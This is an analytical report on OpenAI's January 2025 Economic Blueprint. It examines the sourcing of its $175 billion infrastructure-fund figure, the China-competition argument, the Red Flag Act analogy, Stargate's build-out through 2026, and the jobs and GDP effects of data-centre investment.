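# OpenAI's January 2025 Economic Blueprint: its claims about investment, industry and China, and what followed

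## What the Blueprint said and why OpenAI published it

OpenAI's *AI in America*, subtitled *OpenAI's Economic Blueprint*, is a 15-page policy paper about how the United States should build up its artificial intelligence (AI) industry. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, published it on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump began his second term as president. It makes an argument about competition with China, forecasts jobs and new industry, and lists requests, most of them to the federal government.

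Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote the foreword. It is followed by a page headed "Where We Stand", which lists the company's positions in five bullet points, and then by three parts. "Competitiveness and Security" is about frontier models, OpenAI's term for the most advanced language models. It covers where American companies may export them, how the companies should work with national security agencies, and why a company that volunteers for federal testing should be exempt from state rules on the same risks. "Rules of the Road" covers child safety, data that shows where a picture or recording came from, and users' control over their own information. Most of the economic claims are in the last part, "Infrastructure as Destiny".

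Lehane called the Blueprint a living document. On 20 February, OpenAI added proposals on training workers, according to a note on its announcement (OpenAI, 2025). The February version (OpenAI, 2025) still has the sentence about $175 billion that drew most of the headlines. In March, OpenAI sent the White House further proposals that built on the January paper.

Language models run on specialized chips housed in data centers, buildings that supply the chips with power and cooling. A model needs the chips first for training, when they process enormous amounts of text to set its internal values, and then every time somebody uses it. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *OpenAI outlines how the US could lead the global AI race* that training and use both require so much computing power that technology companies' demand for electricity was on course to strain an aging grid. Capital expenditure is a company's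 spending on long-lived assets such as these buildings, chips and power equipment, as opposed to running costs such as wages.

Developers usually measure the size of a data center campus by the electricity it can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In an October 2025 submission to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) described its building program, Stargate, as a commitment of $500 billion for 10 GW. That is $50 billion per gigawatt, so $175 billion would pay for 3.5 GW.

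### The argument

The economic case in the Blueprint runs in five steps.

1. Leadership in AI depends on chips, data, energy and talent, and the United States is in a race with China that it can and must win.
2. The money to build is ready. An estimated $175 billion sits in global funds awaiting AI projects, while demand for computing power and energy far exceeds supply.
3. If the United States does not attract that money, it will flow to China-backed projects and strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence.
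4. Building the infrastructure will create jobs, modernize the power grid and set off a reindustrialization of the country, that is, a revival of domestic industry.
5. Government should therefore clear the way, with one set of national rules, faster permits, more public spending on power lines, and federal backstops, meaning promises such as purchase commitments that lower the risk to private investors.

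The third step makes the argument urgent, because Washington could take its time if the money would wait or go to Frankfurt or Tokyo. The Blueprint offered no evidence for this step and did not define a China-backed project. It also did not discuss other places the money might go, such as Europe, the Gulf states, or investments unrelated to AI.

The Blueprint makes a flat prediction about the $175 billion, but Lehane was more careful in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint"* (2025). He described the money as "dry powder", meaning money that investors have promised to a fund but the fund has not yet invested. He then asked whether it would come to the United States or go to "potentially PRC-led infrastructure" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China).

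The Blueprint also makes the prediction twice, in different wording. On the page of positions, the United States has to attract the funds, while in the infrastructure section it has to channel them into projects that support "democratic AI ecosystems around the world". A data center in Abu Dhabi that ran American chips and models would count as a success under the second wording, but probably not under the first.

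Steps 2 and 5 seem to conflict, because if $175 billion is waiting to be invested in projects, it is unclear why taxpayers should take on investors' risk. OpenAI answers on the last page of requests that private markets alone may not be enough to pay for all the infrastructure AI needs. The two claims could both be true if the need is far larger than $175 billion, or if the money is held up by permits and power connections that only governments can speed up. OpenAI did not say which it had in mind.

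### Which claims allow a test

The statements in the Blueprint are of different kinds, and few of them come with a number or a date.

| Statement | Kind | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global funds hold money that awaits AI projects | Factual estimate | $175 billion | "Today", so January 2025 |
| The money goes to China-backed projects if the US does not attract it | Conditional forecast | The same $175 billion | None |
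| Infrastructure will create skilled-trade jobs | Open-ended forecast | "Tens of thousands" | "Near term" at most |
| AI will catalyze a reindustrialization | Open-ended forecast | None | None |
| Government should change rules, permits and spending | Policy requests | None | None |

The $175 billion figure is the easiest to check, given some idea of which funds OpenAI counted. The Blueprint gives no source for it. The forecast about China is much harder to check because it concerns what would happen if the United States failed to attract the money. If the money comes, nobody can observe where it would otherwise have gone. A later reader can only check whether Chinese projects were drawing on this kind of fund at all, and whether they could absorb such sums.

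In *AI in America*, a commentary for the AI news site Maginative, McKay asked where and when the jobs would appear, and with what wages and benefits. OpenAI had answered none of these questions. "Tens of thousands" is also a small number of jobs for an economy the size of the American one, and a large construction program could hardly fail to reach it. The claim about reindustrialization is less specific. The word could mean a construction boom, new chip factories, or a general recovery of manufacturing, and whether the claim proves true may well depend on which meaning one picks. OpenAI also attached the condition "if done right", so a failure could be blamed on the execution.

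The requests can be checked only by whether governments granted them, but their wording is loose. For example, OpenAI asked for "dramatically increased" federal spending on power and data transmission without naming a sum.

### The red flag and the automobile

Much of the foreword is about cars. Europeans invented the automobile, Lehane wrote, but in Britain the Red Flag Act of 1865 stunted the new industry. The Act required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag and limited its speed to 4 miles per hour. The United States, by contrast, became the center of the world's car industry after cities supported the switch from horses to cars, states improved their roads, and the federal government cleared the way for a national highway system.

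Lehane drew three lessons from this: early safety rules can make a country lose an industry, public money for roads (today, for power lines) helps private builders, and one national system is better than many different state ones. The third is the argument for pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In *Star-Spangled AI*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, counted the comparison among the Blueprint's more provocative claims because it equates basic AI safety rules with limiting cars to under five miles per hour.

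Parliament wrote the 1865 Act for steam traction engines, heavy machines that mostly did farm work, two decades before the first gasoline cars. It dropped the flag requirement in 1878, but someone still had to walk 20 yards in front of the vehicle. The first motor vehicle on British roads, an imported Benz, arrived in 1888, according to Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic*. By that account, the Acts kept cars from spreading for a few years, until Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 vehicles.

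So there was a delay, and politicians at the time complained about it, but it is less clear how much of Britain's slow start it explains. Britain also had cheap coal and efficient steam engines, a smaller market than America's, and engineering firms that cared more about technical quality than production methods. In America, Vermont also passed a red flag law in 1894 and repealed it two years later. *Make a wish*, an article on the German technology site heise online, noted that the Act applied only in the United Kingdom and suggested that German car makers might see the rest of the story differently.

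The example supports the claim that a rule written for an old machine can hold back a new one until somebody amends it, which is narrower than the claim Lehane wanted to make. It provides little evidence about rules that legislators write for the new machine itself, which were the ones at issue in 2025.

### What OpenAI stood to gain

Nearly everything on the list would have helped OpenAI. Faster permits and cheaper power would have lowered the cost of data centers, and national rules would have spared the company from dealing with fifty state legislatures. McKay saw the company's interest even in the requests that sounded generous. He argued that requiring AI companies to give computing power to public universities would train a workforce on OpenAI's tools at reduced cost. The request that AI be free to learn from publicly available information was relevant to an ongoing lawsuit. TechTarget's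 *OpenAI faces backlash for its Economic Blueprint for U.S* reported that *The New York Times* and other publishers were due in court that same week over OpenAI's use of their articles.

The company also needed capital. It had raised $6.6 billion in 2024 and was seeking support for its plan to become a for-profit business, according to Reuters' *OpenAI urges US to prioritize AI funding, regulation* (2025). Sam Altman, its chief executive, had sought far larger sums. Metz and Mickle's *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity* reported that he had proposed a multitrillion-dollar effort to build chip factories and data centers around the world, in meetings with investors in the United Arab Emirates, chip makers in Asia and officials in Washington. When the Blueprint came out, The New York Times' *OpenAI Courts Trump With Vision for 'A.I. in America'* said it aimed to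 attract investment from the Middle East and avoid strict regulation. OpenAI may well have been seeking some of the global money in the Blueprint for itself.

The timing was related to the change of government. OpenAI had spent the previous year making a similar pitch to the Biden administration, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Emphasizes China Competition in Pitch to a New Washington* (2025), and now had to start again with the Trump administration. Its opponent Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI and owned a rival called xAI, had influence with Trump. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and OpenAI hired a lobbying firm run by Jeff Miller, who was well known in Trump's circle. OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023, the first year it did any, to $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). It planned a gathering in Washington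 on 30 January to open a campaign called "Innovating for America". Nover (2025) listed Alabama, Pennsylvania, North Carolina and New York as further stops.

The outgoing administration complicated the launch by announcing new limits on exports of advanced AI chips the same day, with countries sorted into three tiers. McKay read the Blueprint as endorsing such controls, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls on U.S. Government to Feed Its Data Into AI Systems* read them as the kind of burden OpenAI was complaining about. OpenAI had asked for limits on exporting frontier models to adversaries but had not mentioned the chip rule, which left room for both readings.

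### Reception in January 2025

Some press coverage was favorable. Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, thought the proposals made practical sense and saw very little downside in a modern power grid, even if AI never reached human level. But he doubted that most Americans would accept AI as a new space race and pay for it. Most news reports repeated the $175 billion figure unchanged or made it sound more definite. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI advocates for more funding and 'AI economic zones' to drive innovation* (2025) described it as capital "earmarked for AI".

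Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the paper partly as an attempt to woo the new administration with conservative language, though two years earlier OpenAI had been stressing the dangers of frontier models and the need for oversight. The group found the rest of the paper's suggestions mostly sensible, and singled out special zones with faster permits, closer work with security agencies, and action against AI-generated images of child abuse. It disliked the proposed bargain over regulation because OpenAI asked for total pre-emption of state safety rules and conceded very little in return.

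The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, was much angrier about the tone. He called the paper jingoistic and disingenuous and wrote that reading it made him physically ill. He still agreed with most of its requests, especially those on electricity. His main objection was to the testing scheme, under which companies would receive protection from state law in return for joining voluntarily, but could ignore the scheme when it became inconvenient. A reader replied that Mowshowitz was not the intended audience, and that language he liked would not have worked on the people OpenAI needed to persuade.

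Others were more critical of the substance. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst, told TechTarget that AI companies were trying to please the incoming administration, with China as "a convenient bogeyman". Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told the same outlet that the ideas were unrealistic and ignored inequality and the country's other infrastructure needs. Gizmodo found the plan vaguer on closer reading and objected to giving government data to private companies. The critics focused on OpenAI's motives, tone and views on regulation, and several mentioned China, but none asked where the $175 billion came from.

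## The $175 billion: what it counted and what was invested

The Blueprint's infrastructure section links to an earlier OpenAI paper that gives a source for the $175 billion. *Infrastructure is Destiny* (September 2024) estimates how a very large data center would affect the economies of twelve states. It mentions "$175 billion in global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed" and explains the sum in a footnote.

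Infrastructure funds pool investors' money to buy or build assets such as power plants, networks and pipelines. OpenAI added up the infrastructure funds in four sectors: energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. It included funds that lend as well as funds that buy assets, at every level of risk from "core" (steady assets such as regulated utilities) to "opportunistic". The footnote cites Preqin, which sells data on private funds; a report called *Global Infra Leaders 2024*; and Houlihan Lokey's *Q2 2024 Market Update* (2024), the investment bank's newsletter on digital infrastructure deals and valuations.

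None of these criteria concerned AI, so a fund that planned to invest only in Spanish wind farms would have counted in full. Some of the money was connected to data centers. Good (2024) reported for S&P Global that the asset managers Brookfield and BlackRock had agreed with technology companies such as Microsoft to fund and build energy infrastructure. But these agreements fall far short of showing that $175 billion was waiting to be invested in AI projects.

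The description of the $175 billion changed over four months while the figure stayed the same. In November, "Infrastructure Blueprint for the US" (OpenAI, 2024) described the money as "currently sitting in global funds", dropping the word "infrastructure" from the earlier description. By January, the Economic Blueprint described the funds as "awaiting investment in AI projects" on one page and "waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure" on another. The change may have begun as an attempt to shorten a sentence, but it presented general infrastructure money as AI money without a new count.

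### Dry powder or money still to raise

"Waiting to be committed" is ambiguous, because investors commit money to a fund and the fund's manager later commits it to projects. The $175 billion could therefore be money that investors had committed to funds but managers had not yet committed to projects, or money that funds were still trying to raise.

Both readings fit the size of the market. The consulting firm BCG put infrastructure dry powder at $324 billion in June 2024, and Preqin's *Infrastructure in 2025* (2025) put it at $333.9 billion at the end of 2024. OpenAI's figure is a little over half of either, which is plausible for four sectors. But CBRE Investment Management reported that at least 117 funds were trying to raise over $196 billion in mid-2024, and $175 billion would be about 90% of that. OpenAI probably meant dry powder, since Lehane used that term when he spoke to Axios, but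 the footnote is ambiguous.

Investors mostly keep the cash they have promised until the fund manager asks for it, so the phrase "sitting in global funds" is misleading. According to Preqin, infrastructure fund managers asked for $92.9 billion in the twelve months to September 2024, for projects of every kind. At that pace, they would have needed almost two years to draw $175 billion, even if they had spent it all on AI.

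### Four figures that do not add up

News about AI investment mixes four kinds of figure.

| Kind | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dry powder | Promises to funds that the funds have not yet invested, on a given date | $333.9 billion for infrastructure, end of 2024 |
| Announced plan | What a company intends to spend | Stargate's $500 billion over four years |
| Signed commitment | What a company has contracted to pay, usually over many years | OpenAI's $300 billion to Oracle, 2027 to 2031 |
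| Money spent | Capital expenditure in a past period | Over $210 billion by four companies, third quarter of 2026 |

The same dollar can appear in every row, in which case adding the rows counts it four times. For example, a pension fund promises it to an infrastructure fund, a developer includes it in the announced price of a campus, OpenAI signs a lease for the campus, and the developer then pays a builder.

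Comparing the figures is also risky because they cover different things. Capacity's *OpenAI's IPO is the largest compute procurement vehicle in corporate history* lists OpenAI's commitments as $300 billion to Oracle, $38 billion to Amazon's cloud business over seven years, and $22.4 billion of capacity from CoreWeave, another cloud company. These are payments for a service, so they cover electricity, staff and the supplier's profit as well as buildings and chips. OpenAI's spending plans are less firm than these commitments. It was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), and its revenue in 2025 was $13 billion.

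Money spent is the firmest of the four. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of their total for all of 2024. That puts their 2024 total at about $250 billion, so in the year before OpenAI published the Blueprint, these four companies spent far more than the entire $175 billion pool it described. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. At their third-quarter pace, they would spend $175 billion in about eleven weeks.

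These worldwide totals include equipment from abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in that quarter. Even if the totals were much smaller, infrastructure funds would still have been a minor source of money in January 2025.

### What $175 billion would build

In *Infrastructure is Destiny*, OpenAI priced a 5 GW campus with 2 million AI processors at $100 billion, or $20 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $175 billion would have paid for almost 9 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, estimates about $41 billion per gigawatt. By that estimate, a 5 GW campus would cost about $205 billion, and $175 billion would pay for about 4.3 GW.

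The difference is mostly in the computing equipment. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power. It holds about 1,170 racks with 72 processors each. Twenty-five such campuses make 5 GW and hold 2.1 million processors, nearly the number OpenAI assumed. Their computing equipment alone would cost $140 billion, more than OpenAI's price for the whole campus. The comparison is inexact because the 2026 processors are a newer generation, but OpenAI's price would have covered only about half the total cost.

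### Who paid

Technology companies funded most of the investment from their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle to the four companies above and finds that their combined capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Fitzgerald likewise reports that free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell by 70% in a year for the original four, to $62 billion, and was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

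As their own cash ran short, the companies turned to outside investors and lenders. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. In such deals, infrastructure funds and private equity investors own much of the asset, while banks and private credit funds (non-bank lenders) supply the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these deals can hide risk because the debt does not show up as the technology company's own. In *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, Edwards (2025) pointed to the same danger at the companies that build for OpenAI.

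Infrastructure funds paid for part of the build-out, as OpenAI had hoped. McKinsey's *Private capital lays the groundwork*, which uses Preqin's data, shows that infrastructure fundraising also rose by 58.2% from 2024 to 2025. Investors promised new money as opportunities appeared, which fits badly with the idea of a fixed sum that either America or China would win.

Foreign investors also contributed, though the best-known were not infrastructure funds. The Japanese company SoftBank supplied $30 billion of a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, and about $18 billion of the total was for Stargate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI has raised a truly staggering amount of money* (2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of Stargate's founding shareholders. Lee (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that in November 2026 Gulf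 funds were reportedly discussing joining another funding round of $20 to $30 billion.

### Stargate, from announcement to electricity

Eight days after the Blueprint, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced a new company that would build AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* said the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The partners did not yet have all of that money. SoftBank was to borrow part of the first $100 billion from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

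*OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* describes the plan's expansion to five more American sites at a cost of $400 billion. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that "securing" meant signing contracts. By then, Stargate had become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data center plans.

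*OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers with satellite images and public filings, found seven American sites under development that month, with over 9 GW planned. Only the one in Abilene, Texas, was in operation. OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand Abilene, and Microsoft took the adjacent site.

Abilene is now probably complete. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by 1 November 2026, with 824 megawatts for computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle, which owns the chips, had confirmed six buildings and 618 megawatts in September. Epoch AI inferred the last two from how long earlier buildings took, and such inferences can be wrong. In April it thought four buildings were running, but its later timeline shows only two in service at that point.

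The other sites are still to come:

- Shackelford County, Texas, had no computing equipment running in July, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects a cost of $53 billion. Texas permitted a gas plant of nearly 2.6 GW for it only in November, as Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, reported.
- Milam County, Texas, where SoftBank owns the chips, also had nothing running in July. The projected cost in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* is $32.5 billion.
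- New Mexico was under construction in September, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects its capacity for late 2028.

In August 2026 OpenAI also leased a campus in Ohio for 20 years, with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure planned. The financing had moved far from a simple investment by Stargate's founders. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own the campus. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of losses if OpenAI leaves and SB Energy has to sell, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI had asked the government for backstops, but this one comes from a supplier. The first 800 MW should come online in 2028.

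After 22 months, Stargate had turned about $31 billion of its $500 billion into working data centers, measured by capacity in operation. The partners have also spent money on unfinished sites, but they have not published a total. Most of the American sites are due to be finished in 2028, within the original four years, so the slow start does not mean the project has failed. Abroad, projects in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea were moving ahead by July 2026, while those in Britain and Norway had faltered, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026).

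### Would the money have gone to China?

Altman first used the phrase "no third option" about politics, writing in a July 2024 *Washington Post* essay that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian. In *Infrastructure is Destiny*, OpenAI applied the phrase to capital, which it said would flow to either US-backed or China-backed projects. The financial claim is wrong, because infrastructure funds had plenty of other places to go and were already going there.

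One destination for the money was ordinary energy projects. Energy made up 60% of infrastructure deals in 2023, according to Preqin's *Investments in the energy sector accounted for 60% of infrastructure deals*, and probably few of those deals had much to do with AI. Another was Europe, the focus of three of the five largest funds that finished raising money that year.

China's share was small. North America and Europe accounted for 82% of the capital that infrastructure funds raised from 2020 to 2024, according to Global Infrastructure Hub's *Infrastructure Monitor 2024*. The same share of $175 billion would leave about $32 billion for the rest of the world, where investors particularly favored India. Preqin's *Investors remain upbeat about private markets’ performance and potential* puts the two regions' share at over 90% for the second quarter of 2024. It also shows investors searching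 more often for funds in Asia and the Pacific, so their preferences could have shifted, but that region includes Japan, Australia and India as well as China.

A Treasury rule that took effect eleven days before the Blueprint came out also barred American investors from financing certain Chinese work on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI, and required them to report other deals. The rule exempted publicly traded shares and did not bind independent foreign investors, but it let Washington directly block some of the investment the Blueprint warned about, whether or not the money came to the United States instead.

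Chinese AI relied largely on Chinese money and does not appear to have depended on Western infrastructure funds. OpenAI's own paper of September 2024 described a state-led effort with eight national computing hubs, 17 pilot zones offering financial support, and $31 billion for new nuclear reactors. Companies paid for much of the rest. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and the hedge fund High-Flyer financed the AI developer DeepSeek. Foreigners could invest when the developers Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but each raised only hundreds of millions of dollars.

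OpenAI's claim looks better if "China-backed projects" means projects in other countries that use Chinese money and technology. *Infrastructure is Destiny* cites a count of 155 AI-related projects in 64 countries under China's Digital Silk Road program between 2000 and 2017. American and Chinese suppliers were competing in places like the Gulf, and the United States did well there. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that a consortium of the Emirati company G42 and American partners would build.

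But the Gulf was also a destination for investment. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from local and global investors for data centers in the kingdom, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's report on Gulf data centers (2026). The Iran war made the region less attractive, but the projects did not move to China. The Emirates were revising the design and locations of the Abu Dhabi project after the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

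OpenAI forecast that whatever money the United States failed to attract would flow to China. This remains largely untested, because the United States attracted far more than $175 billion. Some infrastructure money does go elsewhere every year, which provides a partial test. Fund data show that it went mainly to Europe and to energy, which is strong evidence against the forecast. The data provide less evidence about a narrower worry, that some Gulf states would have built with Chinese chips and models without an American offer, because that offer was available throughout.

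## Reindustrialization: the jobs, output and factories expected and observed

OpenAI probably used "reindustrialization" to mean a boom in construction and chip making, rather than a general revival of manufacturing. In its 2024 paper *Infrastructure is Destiny*, OpenAI wrote that AI could power a reindustrialization, and that investment in AI could yield tens of thousands of jobs, growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a modern grid and a network of chip factories. But a politician could easily have read the word in the Blueprint as a promise about factories of every kind.

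### The jobs model

The 2024 paper also contains the detailed jobs forecast behind the claim. OpenAI used IMPLAN, a commercial input-output model based on a table of what industries buy from one another. Given an amount of new spending, say on concrete and electricians, the model estimates the purchases that follow. Builders buy from suppliers, suppliers buy from other suppliers, and their employees spend wages at shops and clinics. Each round of spending is smaller than the last because some money goes to savings, taxes and goods from elsewhere. If every dollar received leads to 50 cents of further local spending, each initial dollar produces $2 of spending in total, including the original dollar.

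OpenAI ran the model for one 5 GW campus in each of twelve states. These are its results for Arizona:

| | Building the campus | Running it, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on the site | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| Jobs at suppliers | 7,127 | 26,016 |
| Jobs from workers' spending | 21,828 | 16,580 |
| Total jobs | 42,955 | 46,596 |
| Labor income | $5.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| State GDP | $6.9 billion | $19.7 billion |

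The construction totals ranged from about 33,000 jobs in New York to 44,000 in Texas, so a single campus would be enough to reach the Blueprint's "tens of thousands". But only a third of the Arizona jobs are on the site, and half come from workers' spending. OpenAI did not say how long the construction jobs would last. The labor income averages over $123,000 per job, which is high for a total that includes so many jobs in shops and restaurants, so it may cover several years of work.

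The operating figures depend on an assumption that the campus would earn $40 billion a year, about three times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Labor income is about a fifth of the $19.7 billion added to state GDP. Most of the rest is presumably profit, and much of that would go to owners outside Arizona.

The $40 billion itself is plausible for a campus with enough customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 paper by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, found that large cloud companies quoted $6.6 to $10.1 million a year to rent a rack of 72 Nvidia processors. OpenAI's 2 million processors would fill about 28,000 racks, which would earn over $180 billion a year at the lower price. Large customers negotiate discounts, and these processors are newer than the ones OpenAI had in mind, but that estimate is more than four times the $40 billion.

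The $6.9 billion that construction would add to Arizona's GDP is only about 7% of the campus's $100 billion cost. The share is small because OpenAI counted only the building and left out networking gear, computers and software. That was reasonable, since little of the equipment would have come from Arizona.

### Spare workers and fixed prices

Input-output models assume that every industry can find more workers and materials at current prices, so no project takes them from another. If an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data center, the model counts a new job and subtracts nothing for the hospital. The assumption is a fair approximation in a deep recession, when many electricians are out of work.

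Spare labor and fixed prices were poor assumptions in 2026. In October, unemployment was 3.6% among construction workers, against 4.1% among all workers (Contractor, *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration's immigration crackdown had worsened a labor shortage and delayed projects. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, found that building costs were rising about twice as fast in the main data center markets as nationally. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also found large price increases for inputs such as memory chips, which together with higher software prices were enough to raise headline inflation.

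It is harder to tell how much other construction the data centers displaced. Collyns's *Data Centers* (2026) lists the crowding out of other investment among critics' main complaints. A contractors' survey in Seattle DJC's *Data center demands are adding pressure to a tight construction labor market* (2026) found that data centers were making it harder to hire even as the rest of the market cooled. But in a cooling market, some of these workers might otherwise have had less work. The home builders' association reported in *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (NAHB, 2026) that data center construction had risen 46% in a year while construction job openings fell. Data center jobs probably displaced some other jobs, contrary to the model's assumption of none, but not one for one.

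OpenAI called its estimates "intentionally low" because they leave out new power plants and chip factories. They do exclude these projects, and a 5 GW campus needs a lot of new power. But including power plants would not resolve the objection about displacement, because building them takes the same electricians as building the campus.

OpenAI's estimate of 14,000 construction workers, or 2.8 per megawatt, may also be too high. Chmura, an economics consultancy, cites a workforce study that found 0.7 to 2.0 construction workers per megawatt at the peak, or 3,500 to 10,000 for 5 GW. If the rest of the Arizona calculation shrank in proportion, the total would be between 11,000 and 31,000 jobs. Some of those would go to people from other states. Greg Wright, who studied data centers and employment for the Brookings Institution, told CBS News that construction companies bring in crews whose need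 for hotels and meals can raise local employment.

Permanent jobs are fewer, and Brookings notes that large data center projects often promise only dozens to a few hundred. OpenAI's ratio of 80 employees per 100 megawatts is consistent with that range, and its total reaches 4,000 because the campus is so large. Brookings also notes that Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025.

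### How much the build-out added to GDP

A model in which prices and interest rates can change gives a better estimate of the effect on the whole country. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used one such model, FRB/US, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Federal Reserve staff have used it for forecasting since 1996.

Furman measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of the excess went on imports, with shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction. He then compared the economy with and without this extra spending.

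The spending raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. Together with the stock market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, it raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points. If the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the level Furman expected at the end of 2026, the build-out alone would raise GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028.

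Furman warned that this was just one model. He also left out productivity gains from AI, though these seem to have been small so far. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and they found only small and mixed effects on the labor market.

Imports matter so much because GDP measures what a country produces, while investment measures what its companies buy. Statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, and then subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, with $70 million for equipment and $30 million for the building, and that 90% of the equipment and 10% of the building come from abroad:

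| | Equipment | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added as investment | $70 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| Subtracted as imports | $63 million | $3 million | $66 million |
| Added to GDP | $7 million | $27 million | $34 million |

Statisticians subtract imports from GDP to remove foreign production they have already counted as investment, not because imports make the country poorer. A server made entirely abroad therefore adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but it can add to GDP later, when its owner sells computing with it. Carpinelli and colleagues expect revenue from new data centers to add about as much to GDP as the investment did. They caution that the statistics may miss some of the American value in a foreign-made server, such as the profit on a chip that Nvidia designed in California.

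In 2025, Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of that year. Many commentators concluded from this that AI was driving most of the economy's growth.

The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. The 92% is a share of growth, which was small because GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter before growing at 3.8% in the second. It also includes imports, ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI. The 0.3% compares the level of GDP after about two years with what it would have been without the extra spending, and it excludes imports.

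Subtracting imports removes most of the gap. Carpinelli and colleagues found that doing so cut technology investment's contribution to growth in early 2025 from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Over the first nine months of the year, it averaged around 20% of growth, and consumer spending contributed more in each quarter. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) similarly found that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth through early 2026, but that imports offset much of this contribution in the quarters when they rose sharply. All such estimates are rough because the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

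### Construction jobs

The Blueprint's forecast of tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs has very probably come true, although official employment figures include no separate count of data center builders. Large data center projects typically employ 1,500 to 3,000 construction workers each, according to ThinkSet, a consulting firm's magazine, so twenty under way at once would employ 30,000 to 60,000.

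The construction industry lost 9,000 jobs in the first eight months of 2025 and then added 52,000 by November, according to Contractor Supply Magazine's *Nonresidential Construction Adds 28,800 Jobs in November* (2025). Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, attributed the increase partly to data centers' need for electricians. Data centers again drove construction job growth in September 2026, according to Seattle DJC's *Data centers power September construction job growth* (2026), which described especially strong hiring of electricians and heating and cooling technicians.

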